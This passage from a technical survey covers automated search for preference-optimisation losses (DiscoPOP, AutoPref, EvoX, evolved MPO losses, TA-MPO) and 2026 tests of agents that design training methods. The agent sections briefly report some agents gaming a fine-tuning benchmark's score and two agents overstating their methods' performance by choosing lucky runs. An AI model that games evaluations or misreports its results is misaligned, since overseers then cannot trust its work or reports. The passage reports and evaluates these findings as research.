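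The first of two partial solutions is to build a smooth approximation of the desired score. Driss and colleagues wanted a reward model whose average scores would put language models in the same order as human votes did. Each model's rank changes in jumps, so they replaced it with a sum of sigmoid functions of score differences, which changes smoothly. Choosing pair weights by this smooth rank raised the rank correlation on held-out models from 0.541 to 0.625, while choosing them by the ordinary loss on the target pairs reached only 0.565. The smooth rank was useful for choosing weights even though training the reward model directly on it gave a much lower correlation, 0.325.

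The other is a standard reinforcement learning technique, which Bechtle and colleagues used for their simulated control tasks. It multiplies the reward of each sampled attempt by the logarithm of its probability and differentiates the average, which gives a gradient even though the reward itself has none. Applied to a judge's scores, it would give an outer gradient for the answers that the model actually writes. But it would also bring back the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid, and the gradients would be noisier.

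## Loss functions and training methods written by language models

In 2024, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 to propose loss functions and named the one they preferred DiscoPOP, short for Discovered Preference Optimization. Other groups have since applied the same search loop to other training objectives, and in several tests in 2026, agents had to put together a whole training method.

### How the DiscoPOP search ran

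Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as a machine-learning researcher trying out loss functions. The prompt fixed β at 0.05 and listed several existing losses as code, each with the score of the model it had produced: 7.888 for DPO, for example, 7.881 for SLiC's hinge loss and 7.84 for IPO. Each round then had five steps:

1. GPT-4 replied with a short rationale, a name and the code of a new loss. The code took the four log-probabilities of each preference pair and returned a loss.
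2. Automatic tests ran the code and checked, for instance, that its output had the right shape. If the code failed, the error message went back to GPT-4, which tried again.
3. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with the new loss, in two passes over about 7,000 preference pairs. All other settings stayed as they were for DPO.
4. The trained model answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up. GPT-4, now as judge, graded the answers from 0 to 10.
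5. The average grade went back to GPT-4 as the "fitness" of the loss, and the next round began.

Here the outer variable is the text of a short program, and the outer score is the MT-Bench average. Each training run took about half an hour on eight GPUs, so training with all hundred or so losses in the search took roughly 400 GPU-hours.

In the one search whose log Lu and colleagues published, GPT-4 started with losses close to those it had seen: DPO with a small margin, then DPO's loss plus the hinge loss (7.738), then the same sum with DPO's part weighted four times as heavily (7.856). Some of its rationales were unsound. For example, it described a loss that scored 7.709 as better than the hinge loss and IPO, which had both scored higher.

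The scores still helped the search. In a smaller trial, Lu and colleagues used the loop to find losses for classifying small images, with and without scores in the prompt. Without the scores, the search did worse and stopped refining earlier ideas, so GPT-4 was doing more than listing losses from its training data.

### A loss with a bump

Write $z=\beta\rho$ for the margin. DiscoPOP mixes DPO's logistic loss with an exponential loss:

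$$f(z) = \big(1-\sigma(z/\tau)\big)\,\log(1+e^{-z}) \;+\; \sigma(z/\tau)\,e^{-z}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

As the margin rises from −0.2 to 0.2, the factor $\sigma(z/\tau)$ rises from 0.02 to 0.98, and the loss changes from almost purely logistic to almost purely exponential.

This design is reasonable away from zero. For pairs that the model orders correctly by a modest amount, the exponential loss has a steeper slope than the DPO loss. A pure exponential would be dangerous for pairs that the model gets badly wrong. Its slope at a margin of −3 is −20, compared with −0.95 for the logistic loss, so a few flipped labels could dominate a batch.

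The problem occurs where the mixture switches between the two losses. At a margin of zero, the logistic loss is 0.693 and the exponential loss is 1. As the margin rises past zero, the mixture moves from the lower curve to the higher one, which creates a bump in a function that otherwise decreases.

| Margin $z$ | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope | DPO loss | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | −0.73 | 1.313 | −0.73 |
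| −0.119 | 0.786 | 0 (bottom of the dip) | 0.754 | −0.53 |
| 0 | 0.847 | +0.78 | 0.693 | −0.50 |
| 0.072 | 0.878 | 0 (top of the bump) | 0.658 | −0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.815 | −0.73 | 0.598 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | −0.61 | 0.474 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.050 | −0.05 | 0.049 | −0.05 |

DiscoPOP breaks the rule that $f$ must slope downwards at zero, because its slope there is +0.78. Every pair starts at zero, so the first step moves it in the wrong direction, towards the dip at −0.119.

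A model trained on just one pair would stay in the dip. With β at 0.05, the bottom of the dip is at $\rho=-2.37$, where the chosen answer is about 11 times less likely, relative to the rejected one, than in the reference model.

Real training does not stay stuck, probably because the bump is narrow. To cross it, a pair needs a $\rho$ of 1.44. If the whole change came from one 200-token answer, each token's probability would have to shift by about 0.7% on average. Updates from other pairs can easily move a margin that far in either direction. Once the margins have spread out, most pairs lie on either side of the bump, where the slope is negative. For margins spread evenly from −1 to 1, DiscoPOP's average slope is −0.47, close to DPO's −0.50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the bump might even help by adding randomness or acting as a kind of curriculum.

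### Failures at other values of β

Lu and colleagues tested other values of β by training GPT-2, a small, older model, to write positive film reviews. At 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP earned higher rewards than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. It had trouble converging when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher.

The bump sits at a fixed margin, so its position in $\rho$ depends on β:

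| β | Bottom of the dip, in $\rho$ | Top of the bump, in $\rho$ | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | stuck writing mostly negative reviews |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | trains well |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | loss spikes, then the model collapses |

At a β of 0.01, the chosen answer has to become over 1,300 times likelier relative to the rejected one before the loss starts pushing in the right direction. Chance variation seldom produces a change that large. Lu and colleagues also suspect that training got stuck in the dip. At a β of 2.5, the slope with respect to $\rho$ is 50 times what it was in the search, and it changes sign within a distance that a single update can cross. Lu and colleagues suggest that clipping large gradients might prevent the collapse.

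The search could not have found either problem, because it trained every candidate with β at 0.05. The fixed value also hid an omission in the code. GPT-4's original loss computed the switch as $\sigma(\rho)$, without β. When β is 0.05, this equals $\sigma(\beta\rho/0.05)$, so both versions would give the same test results. Lu and colleagues noticed the omission afterwards and added β and τ by hand. Five of the seven losses in their catalogue needed this kind of correction, and one had no β anywhere.

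After the repair, the bump also occurs at every value of β, because the slope at zero with respect to $\rho$ is always positive. In GPT-4's version, that slope is $0.077-0.75\beta$, which is positive only when β is below about 0.10. At β = 0.2, the first step would have widened the margin, as it should.

Lu and colleagues proposed that the dip might catch pairs with unreliable labels and keep the model from learning them. After training on the film reviews, 1.35% of pairs lay between the bottom of the dip and the top of the bump. A sentiment classifier rated the two answers in those pairs 0.98 apart on average, compared with 3.9 for all other pairs, so the answers were indeed close in sentiment. But the pairs that ended up below the dip seem to have been almost as close, at 1.14. (The paper's table lists this figure for the pairs above the bump, but the overall average of 3.86 is only possible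 if the figures for the two groups are swapped.) Pairs of nearly equal answers are hard to order under any loss, so without the same breakdown for DPO there is little reason to attribute the result to the dip.

### DiscoPOP's scores

On MT-Bench, DiscoPOP scored 7.916 and DPO scored 7.888. Over the 160 graded answers, DiscoPOP's total was about four and a half points higher, out of a possible 1,600.

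The search log shows roughly how much these scores vary by chance. GPT-4's first proposal subtracted 0.1 from $\rho$ before multiplying by β. This moves the margin by only 0.005, so the loss is practically identical to DPO, yet the model trained with it scored 7.709. That is 0.18 below the DPO model, a gap more than six times DiscoPOP's lead. A separate DPO model that Hugging Face trained with the same recipe scored 7.810.

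AlpacaEval 2.0 has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers with GPT-4's. DiscoPOP's win rate was 13.21% and DPO's was 11.23%, each with a standard error of about one percentage point. Longer answers tend to win such comparisons, so the benchmark also reports a win rate that corrects for length. The corrected rate was 14.78% for DiscoPOP, 12.81% for Lu and colleagues' own DPO model and 14.73% for Hugging Face's DPO model. The two DPO models differed from each other by about as much as DiscoPOP differed from Lu and colleagues' DPO model. In summarising Reddit posts, DPO won 88.3% of comparisons with the summaries that people had preferred, and DiscoPOP won 87.6%.

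DiscoPOP had ranked only sixth of the seven catalogued losses on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues singled it out for its unusual shape and its results on these other tasks, so the later tests played a part in selecting it. On this evidence, GPT-4 found a loss that works about as well as DPO near a β of 0.05, and perhaps slightly better in conversation. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that well-tuned preference losses perform similarly.

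### Cheaper screening in AutoPref

DiscoPOP's search did a full training run with every loss that passed a few simple tests. In *AutoPref*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reject bad candidates earlier. They worked on routing and scheduling problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. A neural network builds each tour one city at a time and samples many tours per problem. Every two tours of unequal length form a preference pair, with the shorter as the chosen answer. Training then raises the probability of the shorter tour relative to the longer one, much as DPO does but without a reference model.

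A language model wrote two programs for each kind of problem. The program $f$ gives the loss for one pair, and the program $g$ gives the pair's weight in light of all the sampled tours. Training minimises the weighted average:

$$\frac{\sum_i g_i f_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Gu and colleagues first searched for $f$ with all weights equal, then fixed the best $f$ and searched for $g$. Searching for both programs at once would make failures hard to interpret, since a bad score could come from either. They accept that searching separately may miss programs that only work well together.

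Before training, a candidate had to pass four groups of checks. It had to run quickly and produce finite losses and gradients. Swapping the two tours had to reverse the direction of the gradients. Rescaling all the costs had to leave the loss nearly unchanged. A weighting program also had to give weights that differed noticeably from pair to pair.

Such checks can catch faults that DiscoPOP's unit tests miss, but whether they do depends on the details of the check. At a margin of zero, DiscoPOP passes the swap test as described, because it pushes both versions of a pair the wrong way and the gradients still reverse. It would fail only on pairs whose margin has an absolute value between about 0.07 and 0.12. A direct check that $f$ slopes downwards at zero would have rejected it.

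Each surviving candidate was tested in two short training runs, one starting from a randomly initialised network and one from a partly trained network. Its score was the average reduction in tour cost compared with PO4COPs, a hand-designed loss of the same form as DPO's. The second run is meant to counter short-horizon bias, because a loss that only speeds up early training gains little when the network is already partly trained.

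Gu and colleagues then used the winning programs to train new networks fully, including on problem sizes not used in the search. The table shows the percentage by which the average solution's cost exceeded that of a strong conventional solver's solution. BOPO is another hand-designed preference loss.

| Problem | PO4COPs | BOPO | AutoPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, 100 cities (searched) | 0.17 | 1.15 | 0.09 |
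| Travelling salesman, 1,000 cities | 10.64 | 17.84 | 9.40 |
| Vehicle routing, 100 customers (searched) | 1.45 | 3.18 | 1.02 |
| Vehicle routing, 1,000 customers | 6.97 | 7.16 | 3.41 |
| Job scheduling, 15 × 15 (searched) | 36.84 | 8.11 | 7.63 |
| Job scheduling, 50 × 20 | 8.00 | 7.70 | 7.64 |

AutoPref's losses outperformed the other preference losses in all twelve settings that Gu and colleagues tested, though some of the margins were tiny. On 100-city tours, the new program $f$ alone cut the average tour length by 0.0039, the new program $g$ alone by 0.0011, and the two together by 0.0067.

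The loss for the travelling salesman problem departs from what the designers of BOPO had assumed. Let $\Delta p$ be the difference in log-probability between the shorter tour and the longer one, and $\Delta o$ the difference in length. Leaving out a step that clips extreme values, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(a\,\Delta p\,(1-b\,q)\big), \qquad q=\frac{\Delta o}{1+\Delta o}$$

with constants $a>0$ and $0<b<1$. A larger difference in length brings $q$ closer to 1 and softens the effect of $\Delta p$, whereas BOPO amplifies it. The weighting program works in the opposite direction and gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in length. Together they let obvious comparisons count for a lot without any single pair producing an extreme gradient.

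The screening and the short runs could carry over to DPO, but DPO has no outer score as exact as the length of a tour.

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, used short runs in a similar loop for language models. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote 50 reward functions over five rounds for training a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Each was tested in a run of only 500 steps, and the whole search took about 40 hours on one consumer GPU. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. The best combination of rewards reached 0.795, against 0.609 for the hand-written rewards alone. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the rewards on the same test questions that they used for the final result, so 0.795 is not a held-out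 score. Five rewards drawn at random scored only 0.047, and they credit the feedback between rounds for the difference. But the random five came from the same search, so that comparison tests the selection of good rewards more than the feedback.

### Evolving the search strategy

In these loops, people decide which earlier candidates go into the prompt and whether the prompt asks for a small correction or a new idea. In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write this search strategy too. Applied to preference losses, their system would add a third level. The first level trains a model, the second searches for a loss, and the third changes how that search works.

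EvoX runs a strategy for a window of candidates, normally a tenth of the total budget, and records how much the best score rises. If the rise is below a threshold, GPT-5 writes a new strategy. Its prompt contains earlier strategies with their results and a summary of the current candidates, including how widely their scores vary. The search then continues from the candidates already found.

One task was to write a program that filters noise out of a changing signal. EvoX began by picking earlier programs at random and stalled. It then switched to refining the best program, which did not help either. At candidate 40 it began to combine programs with different strengths, for example a smooth filter with a fast one, and this brought the largest gain. It later turned to bolder rewrites and finished with small adjustments. After 100 candidates, it scored 34% higher than a search that used the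 random strategy throughout.

Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on 196 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and programming. On 172 open-ended programming problems, its median score was 75.5 out of 100, against 56.2 for the best rival system. None of the tasks involved a preference loss, for which scores would be noisier. If a hundred losses were all equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the second window of ten would contain a new best score 50% of the time, but the tenth window would contain one only 10% of the time. This would look like fast early progress followed by a stall, and EvoX would replace its strategy even though the strategy had not caused the stall.

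Noise also complicates the choice of proposer. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in the same simple evolutionary search on eight tasks, including planning routes, finding equations and improving prompts. Models that solved a task well in a few direct attempts generally finished higher, but some that started out nearly equal finished with very different scores. The best predictor of the final result was how often a search improved on its own best score, which explained about twice as much of the variation as direct ability did. The novelty of the candidates had almost no predictive value.

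Part of this result follows from the set-up. All the searches on a task began with the same candidates, so they could finish with good results only by improving. The successful searches mostly improved in many small steps, though, which the set-up did not require. When Zhang and colleagues mixed models to change how much a search refined its candidates, the results changed as they had predicted. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones may search differently.

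Small steps are useful only if the score is precise enough to show whether they helped. The length of a route can be calculated exactly, so an improvement of 0.1% is real. On MT-Bench, two nearly identical losses scored 0.18 apart, so a proposer that kept refining the latest top scorer would mostly be responding to noise. Averaging four training runs for each loss would halve the noise but increase the compute needed for DiscoPOP's search to about 1,600 GPU-hours.

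### Agents that design a whole training method

By 2026 language models could work for hours as agents, running code, reading the results and deciding what to do next. An agent can therefore carry out the entire outer level of the optimisation. The outer variable is then the whole training procedure, including the data, loss, settings and order of the stages.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents can fine-tune language models. Each agent gets a base model (trained to predict text but not to follow instructions), a target benchmark, and ten hours on one GPU. When the test appeared in March, the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own fine-tuned versions of the models averaged 51.1%. Some agents gamed the score instead of training a better model.

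Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, includes these results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Who trained the model | Function calls | School mathematics | Open-ended chat | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5 | 75.0 | 13.6 | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 37.2 | 30.8 |
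| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 28.5 | 30.3 |
| The developer | 84.0 | 82.2 | 49.2 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four fifths of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. It beat the developer's version at function calls, where a program can check the answer, and fell far short in open-ended chat, where a judge has to compare answers. Preference training is mainly used for the second kind of task. But Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern, so the shortfall in chat may reflect one agent's choices more than a general limit.

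Several systems give the agent more structure. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), DataMaster keeps a tree of attempts at preparing the data, ANDES generates new training data in response to diagnostic reports, and AutoTrainess breaks the work into fixed stages such as planning, training and evaluation. The first two change the data but not the loss, which agrees with Lambert's view that data matters far more than the choice of algorithm. RSI-Dojo generates many practice tasks that developers can use to train a model to be better at training other models.

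AI companies already use agents for parts of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 35% of those that involved launching one. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol fine-tuned Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, by itself from a loosely worded prompt.

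These tasks can all be done with known methods. Inventing a better method, as Lu and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to do, has proved harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a fine-tuning method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, more than seven times what DiscoPOP's search used for training. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. It has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

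GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved, by a generous count, 35% of the human method's improvement. It also made training much slower, and with equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from techniques the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents overstated their methods' performance, partly because they had picked lucky runs.

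Chance could also have affected the results of DiscoPOP's search, but a fixed program ran every test and recorded every score. In Epoch AI's test, the agents ran the experiments themselves and chose which results to report, so the researchers had to check each claim by hand.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data, but neither matched it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among the models with a partial version of the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them, though they add that models from a year earlier would have scored far lower.

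A second test asked agents to do open-ended research rather than improve a number. The researchers who ran it argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and had the papers' own authors review the agents' work. The reviewers rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help but kept pursuing ideas that weren't working. Neither spent even half its budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

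## Loss functions evolved in simulated tasks

DiscoPOP's search had to train a large model for every candidate loss and rely on a judge's noisy grades. Alfano and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) avoided both problems by searching in a robot simulator, where training takes little computing and the true reward is known exactly. However, a loss evolved for robots may not work on language models.

### Replacing the KL penalty

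RLHF and DPO use the KL divergence to keep the trained model near the reference model. Bregman divergences are a larger class of such measures, and KL is one of them. To build one, take any curve $h$ that bends upwards and draw its tangent at a point $q$. The divergence at another point $p$ is the height of the curve above that tangent:

$$D_h(p,q) = h(p) - h(q) - h'(q)\,(p-q)$$

This is zero when $p=q$ and grows as $p$ moves away. Summing $D_h$ over all possible answers compares two language models, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities they give each answer. Mathematicians call the sum of $h$ over all answers a mirror map, so Alfano and colleagues named their method Mirror Preference Optimization (MPO).

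The curve $h$ determines which changes are penalised most. With $h(p)=p^2$, the divergence is $(p-q)^2$, so raising an answer's probability from 1% to 2% is penalised as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. With $h(p)=p\log p$, the sum over answers is the KL divergence, which penalises the change from 1% to 2% about 39 times as much as the change from 50% to 51%.

The derivation of DPO still works with a general $h$. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so the reward minus the slope of the penalty must be the same for every answer. Calling that shared value $c(x)$ gives

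$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[h'(\pi^*(y\mid x)) - h'(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))\big] + c(x)$$

Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels the unknown $c(x)$, just as it cancelled $Z(x)$. For KL, $h'(p)=\log p+1$, and the formula gives DPO's implied reward. The formula requires the slope $h'$ to fall to minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero, which ensures that the best policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. The curve $p^2$ does not meet this condition.

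### A family with three free functions

Putting the new reward into the general preference loss gives a two-stage method. Developers first train a reference model to imitate the chosen answers, and then minimise

$$f\Big(\beta\big[h'(\pi(y_w)) - h'(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)) - h'(\pi(y_l)) + h'(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))\big]\Big)$$

Tang and colleagues varied the function $f$. DPO is the case where $f$ is the logistic loss and $h'$ is the logarithm.

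Alfano and colleagues also derived a one-stage version. If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, its two terms cancel. A separate term for imitating the chosen answer then keeps the model close to the data:

$$-\psi(\pi(y_w)) + \lambda f\big(h'(\pi(y_w)) - h'(\pi(y_l))\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is an increasing function and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. With $\psi(p)=\log p$, a logistic $f$ and $h'(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the objective is ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation), an existing method that needs no reference model. With $h'(p)=\beta\log p$ instead, it is contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), another existing method.

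The outer variable is the parameters of small neural networks that represent $\psi$, $h'$ and $f$. Each network has one layer of 126 units, 14 for each of nine simple increasing functions such as the cube, the exponential and the logarithm. All the weights on these units are zero or positive, so the networks' outputs never decrease as their inputs increase, and the search cannot produce a bump like DiscoPOP's. The network for $f$ outputs the loss with its sign reversed. Extra logarithm and log-odds terms ensure that the networks can still represent DPO and ORPO.

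Evolution strategies adjusted the parameters. Evolving one loss for the main task took 256 outer steps with 256 robots each, or 65,536 trained robots.

### An ant that must stop using one leg

The main task uses a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. It has already learned to walk forward on all four legs, but a new rule heavily penalises using one of them. Under the new rule, the original ant scores 1,700, while a target ant trained directly on the true reward scores 3,900. The task is to make the original ant behave more like the target using only preference pairs, much as fine-tuning changes a language model's style while keeping its abilities.

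The dataset has 1,280 pairs. Each contains two recordings of 1,000 time steps from the same starting position, and a simulated judge picks between them according to the Bradley-Terry model and their true rewards. Alfano and colleagues used three versions:

- **Clean:** every pair has one recording of the original ant and one of the target ant.
- **Mixed quality:** each recording comes from either ant at random. In about a quarter of pairs both recordings show the original ant, so even the chosen one is a bad example to imitate.
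- **Noisy:** the clean pairs, with each label flipped with a fixed probability.

Each entry in the table is the average true reward of 25 robots. Most standard errors are between 30 and 100, but a few are several hundred.

| Loss | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3528 | 2766 | 3082 | 1519 |
| IPO | 3618 | 2937 | 3162 | 1133 |
| SimPO | 3683 | 3117 | 2314 | −3828 |
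| CPO | 3450 | 2322 | 2967 | 2000 |
| ORPO | 3087 | 2500 | 2841 | 1953 |
| Imitation of chosen recordings only | 3287 | 2344 | 2733 | 2049 |
| Evolved on 10% flipped, logistic $f$ | 3789 | 3210 | 3813 | 3279 |
| Evolved on mixed quality, learned $f$ | 3560 | 3627 | 3371 | 2681 |
| Evolved on 30% flipped, learned $f$ | 3931 | 3244 | 3834 | 3417 |

With 30% of labels flipped, DPO left the robot performing worse than before training. None of the existing preference losses beat plain imitation, which ignores the rejected recordings. The best evolved loss brought the robot most of the way to the target ant's performance.

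The evolved losses had an advantage, because the search for each one used the true reward of tens of thousands of robots. Alfano and colleagues tuned the existing losses for each dataset, but those have only a few settings. It is fairer to test an evolved loss on data it did not evolve on. The loss evolved at 30% noise was also the best in the table on clean data and at 10% noise, and at 20% noise it scored 3735 against DPO's 2530. But one loss evolved on mixed-quality data, with a logistic $f$, scored −3967 at 30% noise.

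The new divergences contributed almost nothing. When Alfano and colleagues kept $f$ logistic, the two-stage search recovered DPO and the one-stage search found a variant of CPO. They conclude that KL was the best Bregman divergence for this task and that the important gains came from changing $f$.

The paper's results seem to support a narrower conclusion for noisy labels. The CPO variant, which differs from standard CPO mainly in how it weights the two terms, scored 3279 at 30% noise. That is about 90% of the way from standard CPO to the best evolved loss, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. A learned $f$ clearly helped on mixed-quality data, where it raised the best score from 3210 to 3627. It also helped within the two-stage form, where one learned $f$ scored 2253 at 30% noise, compared with 1519 for DPO. This effect is larger than the one Tang and colleagues found, but they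 tested only standard functions.

### Pushing after the order is right

DPO and most of its relatives push hardest on pairs that the model orders wrongly and ease off once the order is right. The evolved losses keep pushing. Alfano and colleagues give a simplified formula for the one evolved on mixed-quality data. Let $d=\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$ be the chosen answer's lead. Apart from an imitation term, training maximises

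$$1.7\,d + 0.33\,d^2 + 0.36\,d^3$$

The slope of this formula is the strength of the push:

| Lead $d$ of the chosen answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Evolved on mixed quality | 4.70 | 2.12 | 1.70 | 3.44 | 7.34 |

The hand-designed losses RRHF and SLiC both raise the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. RRHF stops as soon as the chosen answer is likelier, while SLiC continues until the chosen answer leads by a set margin, and SLiC did better on every dataset. Alfano and colleagues then removed the stopping point. The resulting linear loss scored 3774 on clean data and 3617 at 10% noise, better than any existing loss they tested. At 30% noise its score fell to 1569, so removing the stopping point is not enough when many labels are wrong.

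The loss evolved at 30% noise handles wrong labels differently from DPO. When the chosen answer is less likely than the rejected one, only the imitation term has any effect. The preference term grows as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Once the model has learned the right behaviour, DPO gives its largest weights to flipped pairs, while this loss does little more than imitate the wrongly chosen answer.

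Alfano and colleagues see a general pattern in which imitation protects against flipped labels but hurts on mixed-quality data, where some chosen recordings are bad examples. Most of the hand-made losses fit this pattern, but the coefficients of the CPO variants show the reverse. The paper reports that the weight on imitation was low in the variants evolved under noise and high in those evolved on mixed-quality data.

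### The evolved losses on language models

The CPO variants performed about as well as CPO when Alfano and colleagues used them to fine-tune language models. The losses with a learned $f$, which had produced the best results on the ant task, performed poorly, though the paper gives no scores for them.

Alfano and colleagues think these losses had overfitted to the ant. Its recordings cover most situations the robot can get into, so a loss can change the policy a lot without leading the robot into unfamiliar ones. Preference data for language models covers a tiny part of what a model could write, and changing the policy a lot can raise the probability of bad answers that appear in none of the pairs. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives this some theoretical support by proving that methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if their data covers all possible answers,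 whereas methods that sample new answers during training need less coverage. This result also applies to ordinary DPO, so it explains why large changes are risky but not how much worse the evolved losses should be.

A simpler problem may also have contributed. In the ant task, the networks only received log-probabilities between about −14 and −8, and Alfano and colleagues note that the losses have a less regular shape outside that range. A whole answer from a language model usually has a log-probability far below −14. If one adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, as DPO does, the simplified formula gives a pair at −50 and −40 (a lead of −10) about 60 times the push of a pair with no lead. Enough pairs like that would dominate training even if the data covered every possible answer. Rescaling the inputs could separate the two explanations, since it would fix this problem but not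 the first.

An earlier version of the paper had reported a successful transfer to a language model. Alfano and colleagues used a loss evolved on mixed-quality ant data to fine-tune Gemma-7B on preference pairs in which a weaker model had written half the answers. The model ordered 62% of test pairs correctly, against 57% with ORPO, and won 53% of direct comparisons with the ORPO model. On a benchmark of about 800 prompts, a 53% win rate is less than two standard errors from a tie. The same loss transferred better to another robot, a one-legged hopper learning from scratch on mixed-quality data. It scored 1735, compared with 975 for ORPO and 1099 for a loss evolved on the hopper itself.

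### TA-MPO

After the learned losses failed, Alfano and colleagues designed one by hand from what they had learned on the ant. Temporally aware MPO, or TA-MPO, begins with imitation and shifts towards preferences as training goes on:

$$-(1-a(t))\log\pi(y_w) \;-\; a(t)\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)\big]-\delta\Big)$$

$t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The constant $\delta$, borrowed from SimPO, sets an extra margin by which the preferred response must lead, so the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart for longer after their order is correct. The three schedules tested for $a(t)$ were linear ($t$), quadratic ($t^2$) and a late switch, $\sigma(20(t-0.75))$, which stays near zero for over half of training and rises steeply around $t = 0.75$.

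They fine-tuned Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on DPO-mix and Capybara, two datasets of about 7,000 pairs each. They then used Llama-3.1-70B to compare the models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval. The table gives win rates as percentages, with length-corrected rates in parentheses. The uncorrected rates have standard errors of about 1.6 points.

| Loss | Gemma, DPO-mix | Gemma, Capybara | Mistral, DPO-mix |
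|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 28.9 (21.9) | 29.2 (25.3) | 31.0 (21.7) |
| ORPO | 27.4 (21.5) | 28.2 (24.2) | 28.0 (21.1) |
| DPO | 30.7 (**31.0**) | 37.9 (32.8) | 32.8 (29.5) |
| SimPO | 32.5 (25.8) | 27.3 (23.6) | 28.1 (22.6) |
| TA-MPO, linear | 31.5 (25.0) | 34.2 (30.0) | 39.6 (30.4) |
| TA-MPO, quadratic | 27.8 (23.2) | 33.4 (29.6) | 36.6 (27.7) |
| TA-MPO, late switch | **35.4** (29.1) | **39.4** (**33.8**) | **41.6** (**30.6**) |

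With the late switch, TA-MPO had the highest win rate in every column. DPO had the best length-corrected rate for Gemma on DPO-mix, at 31.0% against 29.1%. TA-MPO's average lead over DPO across the three columns was 5 points before the correction and less than 0.1 after it, so most of that lead seems to come from longer answers. TA-MPO still led CPO, ORPO and SimPO after the correction.

Alfano and colleagues take these results to confirm that the lessons from the simulated ant carry over to language models, even though the evolved losses did not. Their extra tests on Gemma support some lessons better than others. Raising SimPO's $\delta$ from 0 to 10, to keep the push going for longer, lifted the win rate from 30.5% to 33.6% on DPO-mix but made no difference on Capybara. Adding an imitation term to SimPO brought no gain on DPO-mix but raised the win rate from 27.5% to 35.1% on Capybara.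 TA-MPO, with its late switch, scored four to five points higher than that combination on both datasets.

The best timing for the switch did not transfer from the ant to language models. On all four ant datasets in the table above, the quadratic schedule did best, the linear one came second and the late switch did worst. On language models this order was reversed in every column, with or without the length correction.

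The late switch also closely resembles normal practice. TA-MPO trained for four passes over the data, so the switch came after about three passes of imitation. The DPO and SimPO models had three passes of imitation and then one of preference training. But Alfano and colleagues gave DPO and SimPO a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ in that last pass, a hundred times lower than TA-MPO's base rate, and part of the gain over SimPO may come from that difference. The ant task suggested ideas to test, but tests on language models were still needed to find out which ideas worked and what settings to use.

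### Wider searches and searches on language models

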